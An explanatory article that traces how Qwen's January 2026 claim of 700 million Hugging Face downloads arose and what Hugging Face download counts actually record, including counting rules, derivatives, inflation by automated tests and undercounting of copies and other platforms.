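# Qwen as the Most Downloaded Open-Weight AI Model Family: The January 2026 Claim and the Evidence for It

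## What Qwen, Hugging Face and open-weight models are

Qwen is a family of AI models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Most are language models, which take in and produce text, and Alibaba publishes many of them for anyone to download and run. In January 2026 the Qwen team announced that the family had reached 700 million downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for such models, and called it the most popular open-source AI system in the world. According to Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026), Qwen had overtaken Meta's rival Llama family by October 2025. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) reported that Qwen was still ahead of Meta and Google in August 2026. How much these totals prove depends on how developers publish models, how other people copy and alter them, and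 where downloads are counted.

### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. A program combines the input text with these numbers, through many multiplications and additions, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Repeating this step produces sentences. The parameters are set by training, not by hand, and *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure as applied to the first Qwen models. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in web pages, books and computer code, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not much use as an assistant. Further training on example conversations and human preferences turns it into a chat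 model.

"Weights" is the common name for a model's learned parameters once training has fixed them. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest recent Qwen models, illustrates what a developer publishes. Its name means that it belongs to the third generation and has 0.6 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Qwen's file listing for the model has ten entries. The weights are in a single 1.5-gigabyte file that takes up nearly all the space. A configuration file of less than a kilobyte describes the shape of the network, which a program needs in order to arrange the numbers. A handful of other files contain the vocabulary and the rules for cutting text into tokens, and the rest is mostly a licence and a description.

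A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on its own servers, sells access, and sees every request. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, run them offline and change them, and the developer can't see what people do with them. Downloads attract so much attention because a download is often the last step in the use of an open model that outsiders can count.

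The announcements call such models "open-source". In software, where the term comes from, it means that the author publishes the human-readable source code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. Weights are closer to a finished program than to source code, because a user can run and adjust them but cannot see what went into making them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore requires more in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Along with the weights, a developer must release the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". If the developer cannot legally share the data itself, a full description is enough.

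Qwen3-0.6B meets part of this standard. It is released under Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence that allows commercial use and modification. But the listing doesn't include the training data or training code, and the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) doesn't describe the data in enough detail to recreate it. The report gives the quantity (about 36 trillion tokens) and the number of languages, and says that earlier Qwen models were used to extract text from PDF documents and generate some of the material.

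Alibaba is not unusual here. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the definition requires. Some research projects go further. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network of open-source offices, list OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, as an example of open-source AI and Llama as a commercial system that does not comply.

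"Open-weight" is a more exact term than "open-source" for these models. Lambert and Brand (2026) prefer it in *The ATOM Report* because they track downloads of about 1,500 language models to measure the adoption of any weights available on Hugging Face, whatever the licence and however much the developer has disclosed. The Qwen team uses both terms, sometimes within a few paragraphs of each other. Neither Qwen nor Llama would qualify as open-source AI by the Open Source Initiative's standard, so the January claim should be read as a ranking of open-weight families.

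### The Hugging Face Hub

Hugging Face is an American company, and its Hub is the website where most developers of open-weight models publish them. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the Hub had 13 million users and more than two million public models in 2025. Each model is stored in a repository, a folder that keeps a history of all changes to its files. A repository's address gives the account that owns it, followed by the model's name, as in Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B. The first "Qwen" is an organization account, which belongs to a team rather than one person. Anyone can upload a model with "Qwen" in its name, but only the team can publish under this account.

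Each repository's page on Hugging Face shows its own download count. The counter registers requests for certain files, as Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains, and receives no information from the user, so the count doesn't measure how many people downloaded, installed or used a model. To get a total for a model family, someone has to decide which repositories belong to it and add up their counts. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a dashboard for organizations on a paid plan, which shows the total downloads of all the models and datasets they have published, for the last month or for all time. That total covers only the organization's own account, so it leaves out copies and variants that other people have made, which can be numerous for a popular model.

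### How one model becomes many

A derivative is a model made from another model. The Hub tracks derivatives through the model card, a description file in each repository with a block of labels at the top. A person who uploads a derivative can add the label "base_model" followed by the address of the original. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists the relations that the label can express: fine-tune, adapter, quantized version and merge, which combines two or more models. If the uploader doesn't state the relation, the Hub infers it.

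A fine-tune is an existing model trained further on new data. The Hub user iromu made *Qwen3-0.6B-tools* by training Qwen3-0.6B for tool calling, which means producing requests that another program, such as a search engine or a calculator, can carry out. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining because the model already has a general command of language. If the training changes all the parameters, though, the resulting file is as large as the original.

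An adapter avoids this. The most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which iromu also used, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. A layer's weights form a table, or matrix, *W*, with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA trains two smaller matrices, *B* (*d* × *r*) and *A* (*r* × *k*), where *r* is a small number, and the adapted model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. For a 1,000 × 1,000 table and an *r* of 32, the correction takes 64,000 numbers instead of a million. The creator can publish only the correction, or add it to the original weights and publish the result as a complete model. The course notes *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026) recommend the first option to beginners because the file is small and stays separate from the base weights. An adapter doesn't work without its base model, so its users also need a copy of that model, which many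 will download from the original repository.

Quantization involves no new training. The published Qwen3-0.6B stores each weight in 16 bits. A quantized version typically divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale for each block, and rounds every weight to one of a few steps on that scale, which may need only about four bits. This makes the model much smaller but somewhat less accurate. Another user, eugenehp, has a repository called *qwen3-0.6b* that contains both forms. The four-bit file is roughly a quarter of the size of the original and is in GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers. Hugging Face advises developers to put quantized versions in separate repositories, linked to the original by the base_model label. One model can therefore end up in dozens of repositories, each with its own download counter, under the accounts of people with no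 connection to Alibaba.

The base_model label makes derivatives easy to count, but the Hub does not check that a model with the label contains anything new. Positron AI uploaded *Qwen3-0.6B (CI source mirror)*, an exact copy of Qwen3-0.6B, for its automated software tests, changing only the description. The Hub still lists the copy as a fine-tune. The label also connects models from the same developer. The tags reproduced in techfordev's *Qwen Qwen3 0.6B* list Qwen3-0.6B itself as a fine-tune, because Alibaba made it from its own base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. A count of models "built on Qwen" may therefore include plain copies and Alibaba's own releases, unless the person counting excludes them.

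Qwen3-0.6B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component that selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the same generation, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token. As its name indicates, it has 30 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. Running it takes roughly as much arithmetic as running a 3-billion-parameter model, but the computer needs enough memory for all 30 billion, so the total is the better guide to who can run the model at home. Lambert and Brand also use the total when they sort models by size.

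### Alibaba and the other developers

Alibaba, best known for its online shopping platforms, introduced Qwen through Alibaba Cloud, a unit that dates from 2009 and rents out computing power and software to other companies. The name is short for Qianwen, "thousands of prompts" in Chinese. The first version, Tongyi Qianwen, came out in April 2023, and Alibaba Cloud (2023) described it as proprietary in a press release that August. The Qwen name has therefore covered closed as well as open models from the start, and only the open ones can appear in Hugging Face's figures.

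The open releases began on 3 August 2023 with two 7-billion-parameter models, the base model Qwen-7B and the chat model Qwen-7B-Chat. Alibaba was the first big Chinese technology company to open its language model, according to Fan (2023), in *Alibaba doubles down on LLM race*. The licence was more restrictive than Qwen3's is now. TechNode's *Alibaba open sources two large models with 7 billion parameters* (2023) reported that companies could use the models for free only if they had fewer than 100 million monthly users. That condition alone would keep the models from meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition of "open-source", which requires a licence to allow use for any purpose. A 14-billion-parameter model followed in September.

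In March 2026 Alibaba moved Qwen and its research laboratory Tongyi into a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, under the direct control of the chief executive, Eddie Wu. Press reports still often attribute Qwen to Alibaba Cloud. Hall (2026) noted in *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* that the change came shortly after the head of the Qwen model division, Lin Junyang, had left. In its results for the quarter to June 2026, Alibaba Group placed the laboratories that make the models in a different division from the cloud business.

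When Qwen first appeared, Llama was the leading open model. Meta had initially offered the weights of the first version, then spelled LLaMA, only to researchers, but they leaked in March 2023. *China's LLMs Open Up*, an article from that summer by the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the subsequent wave of open models to this leak. Qwen was part of that wave. Bai and colleagues based its network design on LLaMA's, with some modifications, and wrote that LLaMA was "widely regarded as the top open-source LLM" (large language model). Alibaba trained Qwen's weights itself, so Qwen is not a derivative of Llama in the Hub's sense. Llama remained a default choice for people who wanted a model to build on, and Lambert and Brand date its strongest period to the second half of 2024 and the first months of 2025, after the release of Llama 3.

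Two other developers are often compared with Qwen. Mistral, a French company, was the earliest leader in Lambert and Brand's data because many people used its 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 as a base. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became famous in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. It is strongest among very large mixture-of-experts models, which comparatively few people can run themselves.

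Alibaba has published Qwen models on both Hugging Face and ModelScope since the first release. Alibaba Cloud launched ModelScope in November 2022, and it works much like Hugging Face, with repositories and organization accounts. The Shanghai government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) called it China's largest open-source AI community, with 16 million users in the middle of 2025. Hugging Face does not count downloads from ModelScope, and Lambert and Brand name such traffic as one reason their figures may understate the popularity of some families. Alibaba's totals for all platforms together can therefore be larger than the Hub's count, and nobody can check the difference from Hugging Face's data.

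## What was announced in January 2026 and who said it

In the January announcement, the Qwen team supplied the totals for Alibaba's own models, while the comparisons with Llama and other rivals relied on download counts that someone had collected from Hugging Face. Press reports mixed these figures, often without saying who had produced each one. The same confusion had arisen in December over an earlier total of 600 million.

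### The 600 million downloads of 2025

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said at the company's cloud conference on 24 September 2025 that Tongyi Qianwen had over 600 million downloads worldwide and more than 170,000 derivatives, according to the English version of his speech in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. Five days later, Alibaba (2025) repeated both numbers on its website but said the 600 million downloads covered "its Qwen and Wan series". Wan is a separate family of models for generating images and video, so the total for Qwen alone was presumably lower.

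Neither version names the platforms. An earlier interview with Zhou Jingren, the head of Alibaba's Tongyi laboratory, took place shortly before the company released Qwen3 in April 2025. Pandaily's published text, *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, puts Qwen's downloads at 300 million, 250 million of them from the previous seven months, and says this total combines Hugging Face, ModelScope and similar sites. The September total was probably also a sum over several platforms, though Alibaba didn't say so.

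The company kept using the number through the autumn. On 27 November, two months after Wu's speech, the World Internet Conference (2025) published a text about Alibaba Cloud on its website that still listed more than 600 million downloads and over 170,000 derivatives.

Alibaba's September download total reappeared in the news in mid-December. On 14 December, Brand and Lambert (2025), the two analysts behind the ATOM Report, published *2025 Open Models Year in Review* in Lambert's newsletter. They wrote that Qwen had overtaken Llama both in total downloads and as the model people most often fine-tune, but their entry on Qwen gives no download total. A day later, Çelebi (2025), in *Alibaba's Qwen3 surpasses Llama as top open-source model*, reported that Qwen3 had passed Llama "with over 600 million downloads" and credited this to the review. TechBriefly gave the same total just before a summary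 of the review, without a source. Çelebi seems to have attached Alibaba's number to the outside analysts' ranking, which made a company figure look independent.

Both articles also attributed the entire total to Qwen3, the newest generation, but this doesn't fit Alibaba's own numbers. The company had already counted 300 million downloads before Qwen3 came out, so Qwen3 could account for at most half of the 600 million. The later 300 million also included downloads of Wan and older Qwen models.

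### The sequence in January

On 7 January 2026, Lambert's newsletter Interconnects published *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. The charts used download data for 1,152 language models, an earlier version of the data that Lambert and Brand later used in the ATOM Report. In a chart of December downloads by developer, Qwen had more than all the other developers shown combined. The accompanying text gives no cumulative total for Qwen, and it describes Hugging Face downloads as "a very noisy metric" but the best one available.

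AIBase published its research on Friday 9 January. The press called AIBase a consultancy, and it also runs a website with AI news and a directory of AI tools. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported the research on Monday 12 January, and other outlets followed the same day. *Alibaba Cloud's Qwen Hits 700 Million Downloads, Developers Swarm* (Lahiri, 2026) covered it for investors. The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted another account, *Qwen tops global AI rankings with 700 million users* (2026). Both articles open with the figure of 700 million downloads on Hugging Face as of January but don't say who counted them. They credit AIBase only with the comparison for December and a remark about how widely developers use Qwen.

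The first article to put a name to the 700 million was the one by Xinhua, China's state news agency, on Tuesday 13 January. It credited the total to the Qwen team and quoted an unnamed researcher from the team. The article has six claims about Qwen's standing, with different credits:

| Claim on 13 January 2026 | Credit in the article | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| 700 million downloads on Hugging Face, which makes Qwen the most popular open-source AI system worldwide | The Qwen team | 600 million in September 2025, for Qwen and Wan, with no platform named |
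| Nearly 400 open models | The Qwen team, by implication | Over 300 in November 2025 |
| More than 180,000 derivatives | The Qwen team, by implication | About 170,000 in September 2025 |
| The fastest download growth among "the five major open-source model vendors" since mid-2025 | The Qwen team | None traced |
| More cumulative downloads than Llama by October 2025 | "Data from Hugging Face" | The newsletter's review of December 2025, which gives no month |
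| More downloads in December 2025 than Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu AI, Moonshot and MiniMax combined | "Data from Hugging Face" | The newsletter's charts of 7 January |

The Qwen team was well placed to know the first number, since it could see its own account's total on Hugging Face's dashboard for organizations. But the article doesn't say whether the team used that total, or whether the number covers only the official Qwen account. The growth claim is the weakest of the six because the article doesn't name the other four vendors or give any rate. A family can also have the fastest growth rate because it started from a smaller total.

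The 700 million also doesn't continue the series of totals from 2025, so the difference between them is a poor measure of how fast downloads grew. If the totals were comparable, Qwen would have gained 300 million downloads in the five months before Wu's speech and only 100 million in the three and a half months after it, when the team claimed the fastest growth of any major vendor. More likely, Alibaba changed what it counted. The January total covered only Qwen downloads on Hugging Face, while the earlier totals probably included ModelScope, and the September one included Wan.

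Xinhua credits the last two claims to "data from Hugging Face", which could mean that Hugging Face made the comparison or that someone else made it using Hugging Face's counts. Xinhua quotes nobody from Hugging Face, and the December comparison has a plausible outside source.

### Where the comparison with eight rivals came from

Interconnects made the December comparison in two charts. The first showed that the five most downloaded Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, had more downloads than all the tracked models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax. The second compared every Qwen language model in the data with those six rivals plus DeepSeek and Meta. These are the same eight rivals as in Xinhua's article, since Z.ai is the name Zhipu AI uses internationally.

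The match is meaningful because these eight aren't the obvious ones to choose. Xinhua called them "the next eight most popular models", but a ranking by popularity probably wouldn't have left out Google. Interconnects counts Google among the five organizations whose models people fine-tune most. In Hugging Face's count for 2026, as reported in CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), Google's models had about 418 million downloads and Meta's had 227 million. That count covers a later period and may include Google models that aren't language models, but the gap is large enough to make it doubtful that Google was outside the top nine in December.

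The list also includes several companies with few downloads. Interconnects compares the adoption of the newer entrants, among them Z.ai, Nvidia, Moonshot and MiniMax, to "a rounding error". The newsletter charted them to show how little difference they had made. The eight were therefore chosen to suit one article's argument, and "next eight most popular" looks like a misreading. The phrase is also imprecise because the list consists of developers, each with many models.

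AIBase's research came out two days after the charts. According to Lahiri, AIBase cited Hugging Face data and found that Qwen's "estimated downloads" in December exceeded the combined total of the next eight most popular models. MEXC's version leaves out "estimated". Neither article gives the December numbers, links to AIBase's text or explains how AIBase made its estimate, so there is no published method to compare with the newsletter's.

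The two articles are probably not independent sources for what AIBase wrote, either. Both quote a sentence in which Qwen's success marks "a historic peak for [Chinese] open-source large models". The brackets show that an editor replaced a word, and two editors are unlikely to have made the same replacement independently. Both writers most likely took the sentence from the South China Morning Post, which Lahiri cites. Alibaba owns that newspaper, as MEXC mentions.

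Between them, the two articles name five of the eight rivals in AIBase's comparison (Meta, OpenAI, Zhipu AI, Moonshot and MiniMax), and all five are on the newsletter's list. AIBase also used the same month, number of rivals and kind of comparison as the newsletter, and reached the same result. It is therefore likely that AIBase retold the newsletter's analysis and that Xinhua's article repeated it with the names restored, though no source confirms this inference. AIBase could have added up Hugging Face's counts itself, but it would then have had to choose the same unusual set of competitors within two days of the newsletter.

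If the inference is right, the newsletter, the consultancy and the "data from Hugging Face" are all one piece of evidence. That evidence is fairly good, because Lambert and Brand have no stake in Qwen and disclose how many models they track. But it supports a narrower claim than the press reports made. In one month, among the language models the two analysts had chosen to track, Qwen had more downloads than eight selected developers combined. The newsletter's heading, that Qwen had more downloads than "roughly the rest of the open ecosystem", was more qualified than the later versions.

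The claim that Qwen overtook Llama is harder to trace. The December review reports it without giving the month, and Xinhua's article dates it to October without naming an analyst. The wording is less of a problem here because the claim compares only two families, and anyone who had kept records of their download counts could check it.

### The report of one billion downloads

China Daily (2026) republished the Xinhua text on 20 January with the 700 million total unchanged. On 22 January, KrASIA, which covers Asian technology companies, reported a larger total in a two-sentence news item, *Qwen tops global open-source models*. It gives Qwen over one billion downloads and more than 200,000 derivatives, "according to Hugging Face". This is the earliest report of one billion downloads that can be traced. KrASIA provides no link, names no one at Hugging Face or Alibaba, and doesn't say whether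 the total includes other platforms.

Growth can't explain the difference. Going from 700 million on 13 January to a billion on 22 January would take more than 30 million downloads a day. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* cites a later Hugging Face count of 2,045 million Qwen downloads in 2026 by August, or roughly nine million a day. At that rate, nine days would have added about 80 million. The 700 million figure may have been a few weeks old when the Qwen team released it, but that would explain only part of the difference.

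The ATOM Report, by Lambert and Brand, puts Qwen at almost a billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, two months after KrASIA's item. The report tracks only selected language models, so the total for all Qwen repositories would have reached a billion sooner, but it could not have risen there from 700 million in nine days.

The one billion figure was most likely a total for all platforms that KrASIA or its source mistakenly attributed to Hugging Face. Alibaba had counted downloads across all platforms in the spring of 2025, and it did so again in August 2026, when it announced three billion downloads. CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, said at the time that the three billion covered all platforms, including ModelScope. If the one billion was also a total for all platforms, it and the 700 million figure could both have been true in the same month. KrASIA's item does not settle this,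 and it is poor evidence for a billion downloads on Hugging Face.

The figure of 200,000 derivatives is easier to believe as a continuation of Alibaba's earlier number. KrASIA also reported that developers were making about 200 new Qwen-based models a day. At that pace, 170,000 in late September would have grown to about 194,000 by 22 January. The figure could also have come from mistaking repositories tagged with Qwen for models based on it. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gives more than 200,000 for the former and more than 113,000 for the latter.

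### Downloads, users and installs

Some retellings changed the unit as well as the source. MEXC's headline gives the figure as 700 million "users", although the article correctly refers to downloads. Open Source For You's *Alibaba's Qwen Overtakes Western Rivals In Global AI Adoption* refers to installs in one place and downloads in another. Both substitutes are wrong because Hugging Face doesn't count people or installations.

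Alibaba has reported far fewer users than downloads. In September 2025, when it reported 600 million downloads, it also said that over a million companies and individuals were using Qwen through Model Studio, its paid service for developers. The largest user figure from those months is for the Qwen app, a consumer chatbot that Alibaba launched in public beta on 17 November. According to TechBriefly, the app had 30 million monthly users by early December. It also passed 10 million downloads in its first week, but those were phone installs and are not part of the 700 million downloads on Hugging Face.

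## What a Hugging Face download count records

If the January figure came from Hugging Face's own counters, people and programs requested certain files from Qwen repositories about 700 million times. The number of people this represents depends on which requests Hugging Face counts and what kinds of software send them.

### The counting rule

Large models often have their weights split across many files. If the Hub counted every file, one person fetching one model could register as dozens of downloads. Hugging Face avoids this by counting only requests for particular files, which it calls query files. The default is config.json, the configuration file. The Hub also looks for config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml and meta.yaml, which are less common.

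Under the default rule, a program that loads Qwen3-0.6B requests config.json, and the server adds one to the repository's download count. The program also requests the 1.5-gigabyte weights file, the vocabulary and any other files it needs, but these requests don't change the count. The counter therefore tracks requests for a file of less than a kilobyte, on the assumption that anyone who wants it also wants the weights. The count includes requests for the configuration file alone and misses downloads of the weights alone.

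A request can count as a download even if the server doesn't send the file. Hugging Face counts every GET request, which asks for a file, and every HEAD request, which asks only for information about the file, such as its size. Taken literally, this means that a program that sends a HEAD request for config.json and then a GET request for the same file adds two downloads.

The Hub counts downloads of some models by other rules. A library, the code a program uses to load models, can have its own list of files to count in place of the default. For the nemo library, the Hub counts every file ending in ".nemo". For diffusers, a library for image-generation models, it counts an index file and also any weights file at the top level of the repository, because some image programs require users to download the weights by hand. GGUF files don't belong to a single library, so the Hub counts each one.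 Most people need only one, but someone who copies a whole repository of ten quantized versions adds ten downloads to the count.

The rule seems to be stable, since participants in the Hugging Face forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (June 2026) describe it in the same terms. Lambert and Brand define a download more loosely, as any request to the address that serves model files, but this doesn't affect their numbers because they take the totals from Hugging Face.

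Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly than model downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all files that one IP address fetches from a dataset within five minutes count as a single download. Until September 2024, Hugging Face used a different method for datasets, which excluded its own automated tests. The documentation for models mentions neither a time window nor an exclusion for tests.

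### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that three users load models over 30 days, that each load from the Hub sends one request for config.json, and that loading a saved copy sends none.

- A software company tests its product with a small model. The test runs 200 times a day, each time on a fresh machine without a saved copy.
- A student downloads a model to a laptop once and uses it every day.
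- A cloud company copies a large model to its own servers once and runs it for five million customers.

| Invented case | Downloads on the public counter | Downloads if each user counts once a day | People who use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | 6,000 | 30 | 0 |
| Student | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cloud company | 1 | 1 | 5,000,000 |

The small model finishes the month with 6,000 times as many downloads as the large one, although no one reads its output. The third column uses a stricter rule, which *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) applied to Hugging Face's internal records. It counts at most one download per user, per model, per day. The column assumes that the test always logs in with the same account. The rule removes most of the repeat downloads but still doesn't count the cloud company's customers, who never contact Hugging Face.

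The five-minute rule for datasets might not help much here. If the company spreads its 200 tests evenly over the day, they are 7.2 minutes apart, so all of them would still count. If it runs them in one batch lasting an hour, they would count as about a dozen downloads, provided the machines share an IP address.

Whether the student registers only one download depends on the software. A program can contact the Hub before it opens a model that is already on the disk. In *Default to downloading model from local files only when in offline mode*, a proposed change to Hugging Face's download library, debanjum describes how the library, without an internet connection, waited for its request to fail before using the saved copy. With a connection, such a request for config.json would count as a download. A student whose program checks for updates at each start could therefore register 30 downloads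 in the month instead of one.

### What inflates the count

Longpre and colleagues give a real example of automated tests raising a download count. OPT-125M is a small, old language model from Meta that hardly anyone still uses, but its count keeps rising because vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads it automatically as part of its software tests. Lambert and Brand say that automated tests, bots and repeated downloads inflate the totals of small models in particular. To check that a program works with a certain type of model, a developer will normally choose the smallest one available. Qwen has many popular small models, so its total probably includes more of this traffic than the total of a family with mostly large ones.

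Services that run models can also add to the count. In an old forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak asked why a private model had 11 downloads when its owner had only looked at the page. Hugging Face confirmed in a reply that its own hosted service loaded models in the background, which raised the count. It added that it might exclude such loads, so this may have changed.

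Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, are a newer source of automated traffic. Hugging Face began labelling their requests in April 2026 and had recorded tens of millions by the start of July. Not all of these were downloads, since agents also search the Hub and upload files. A few users can produce a large part of this traffic. In May, Cursor's command-line agent accounted for 15 per cent of the labelled requests but 7 per cent of the users.

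Some people may also inflate a count on purpose. *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* (Praas, Balland and Ríos, 2025) mentions that a user can download a model repeatedly to improve its apparent performance. The paper doesn't accuse any developer of doing so, and there is no evidence that Alibaba has.

The largest anomalies have no public explanation. In *Report*, llama-anon pointed to 758 million downloads in one month for an audio model on MIT's account and asked whether the counter was faulty. That is more than the total the Qwen team announced for its entire family since 2023. Lambert and Brand filtered abnormal spikes out of the older part of their data for this reason, but a company can quote a raw total that includes them.

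### What the count misses

The most obvious gap in the download count is use by large organizations. A company that runs an open model for its customers will usually keep a copy on its own servers, and a business with strict security rules may copy a model into a private network once and never return to the Hub. The count includes the first copy but none of the later use. It probably understates the use of large models the most, because few people can run them at home and most of their users reach them through a company's servers.

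The count also excludes downloads from other platforms, which matters more for Qwen than for Llama. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) notes that Hugging Face isn't accessible in China, so its download counts for Chinese developers' models mostly leave out users in China. Many of those users presumably get Qwen from ModelScope.

A third gap, and a large one, is that an official account's count leaves out downloads of copies hosted by other accounts. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community had 16.4 per cent of all downloads, more than any original developer. That account repackages other developers' models for the desktop program LM Studio. Qwen's official account had 4.6 per cent. A single converted copy of one small Qwen model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, had another 0.9 per cent,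 about a fifth as much as the entire official account. Researchers can also credit downloads of copies to the original developer by following the base_model labels back to the first model in the chain, as Longpre and colleagues do for some of their charts. Companies rarely say in their announcements which method they use.

Finally, the rule can miss ordinary downloads. In *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a developer found that neither of the two ways people fetched a model raised its count, apparently because the repository had no query file. The developer added a dummy config.yaml, and requests for that file did count. In *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, two models stayed at zero for months although both had a config.json. The cause was a label that associated them with a particular library, and the count appeared once the owner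 removed it. Errors like these mostly affect unusual models. Official Qwen language models come in a standard format, so such undercounting probably explains little about their totals.

### The two counters, and totals that fell

Hugging Face keeps two public download counts for each model. The model's page shows the count for the last 30 days. The other count covers all downloads since the repository was created, and a program has to request it by name. A participant in *Model download statistics* warns that the Hub otherwise usually returns nothing for it. The public interface provides no history. When hongrach asked for monthly or yearly figures in *How to track dataset downloads over time?*, the answer was that only these two counts are available, unless an organization pays for a plan that shows the history of its own repositories. Outsiders who want a time series have to save the totals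 every day and subtract each one from the next, as Lambert and Brand have done since the summer of 2025.

The 30-day count goes down whenever a busy day drops out of the window and a quieter one replaces it. The all-time count should only go up, but in June 2026 a user who saved daily totals noticed that several were shrinking:

| Model | All-time downloads, 8 June 2026 | All-time downloads, 13 June 2026 | Change |
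|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

People presumably kept downloading these models during the five days, so the counter must have lost more than the table shows. Someone from Hugging Face later replied in the *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* thread that this was a known issue the company was working on, but gave no cause. It could have been a correction or a software fault, and the two would look the same from outside. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, the Hugging Face researcher Yacine Jernite, writing as yjernite, lists the removal of spam downloads among the things that affect the numbers and says that it can happen after the fact.

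The falls show that an all-time total can later be revised down, though they came five months after the January announcement and aren't direct evidence about the 700 million. A revision of 8.6 per cent to a total of 700 million would remove about 60 million downloads. The revisions also differed from model to model, so they can change the gap between two families as well as each family's total. Monthly downloads calculated from saved totals will be too low, or even negative, for the month of a revision, and the public data don't show how much of the drop is real.

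### Counting downloaders instead of downloads

Hugging Face has much more detailed data than it publishes. Organizations on its most expensive plan can pay extra for a log of every request to their repositories. Each entry includes the time, the country, the type of request, the name of the program that sent it, and a scrambled code for the user's account, or for the IP address if the user wasn't logged in. The code doesn't reveal who the user is, but it is the same each time, so the organization can tell a thousand users with one request each from one user with a thousand. The organization could also separate HEAD requests from GET requests, or exclude programs that look like automated tests.

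Even these logs don't give an exact count of people. Everyone in an office may share an IP address, while rented machines often get a new one each time they start, so an automated test run on them can look like many users. A count of unique downloaders would still be far more informative than a total of requests. Only an account's owner can get its logs, so Alibaba could publish such a count for Qwen if it pays for the service, but outsiders can't calculate one.

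Other software archives publish both numbers. Bioconductor, a collection of software for biologists, lists the number of distinct IP addresses next to the downloads for each package. Bioconductor's *Download stats for software package ExperimentHubData* (2026) lists 3,515 downloads from 918 addresses in February 2026 and 1,710 from 1,105 addresses in March. Downloads fell by about half while the number of addresses rose by about a fifth. A small package is an extreme case, but the example shows that no fixed ratio converts downloads into users.

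For Hugging Face, the best substitute is data from Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work for the company. They counted 2.2 billion downloads across the Hub from June 2020 to August 2025, counting each user at most once per model per day. The public counters stood at 45.4 billion, about twenty times as many, on 1 October 2025, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*. Neither the later date nor the rarely used models that Longpre and colleagues left out, which had only 2.4 per cent of downloads, can explain a gap this large. Most of it probably comes from users requesting the same model many times in a day.

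The amount of repetition varies between models, so Qwen's 700 million cannot simply be divided by twenty. The ranking of developers suggests how much it varies. Among models less than a year old, DeepSeek had 9.6 per cent of the downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data and Qwen had 4.6 per cent, but Qwen is far ahead of DeepSeek in Lambert and Brand's data, which use the public counters. Part of the reason may be that many people tried DeepSeek's R1 when it became famous, while a smaller number of users and automated systems downloaded small Qwen models repeatedly. The datasets also differ in coverage, because Longpre and colleagues included image and audio models and left out Qwen's older models.

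The same ranking supports the claim about Llama more strongly. Meta isn't among the ten leading developers of recent models, and the tenth had 2.2 per cent, so Qwen had at least twice Meta's share. This comparison excludes Llama 3.1, one of Meta's most popular releases, which came out just before the period began. It is still the only evidence from user-level data on the January claim, and it favours Qwen.

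Praas and colleagues describe these figures as counting one download per user, which slightly overstates how strictly repeat downloads are filtered, since a user who fetches a model every day for a month counts 30 times. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* defends this choice, arguing that repeated activity over several days is often the best available sign that someone is still using a model. However, an automated test that runs every night produces the same pattern. To limit that problem, the main analysis excludes downloads of models more than a year old, since old models such as OPT-125M get much of their traffic from outdated software. Without the age limit, models from before the chatbot era account for a much larger share of downloads.

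### Why researchers use the counts anyway

No other measure combines the practical advantages of public download counts. Anyone can look them up for any public model without the developer's permission. The records go back to 2020, and the same counting rule applies to all language models in the standard format, whether they come from Alibaba, Meta or a student. The alternatives cover less. Data from services that run models, for instance, reflect each service's customers and selection of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* therefore treats downloads as a sign of relative attention and reuse, and does not claim that they measure deployment or revenue.

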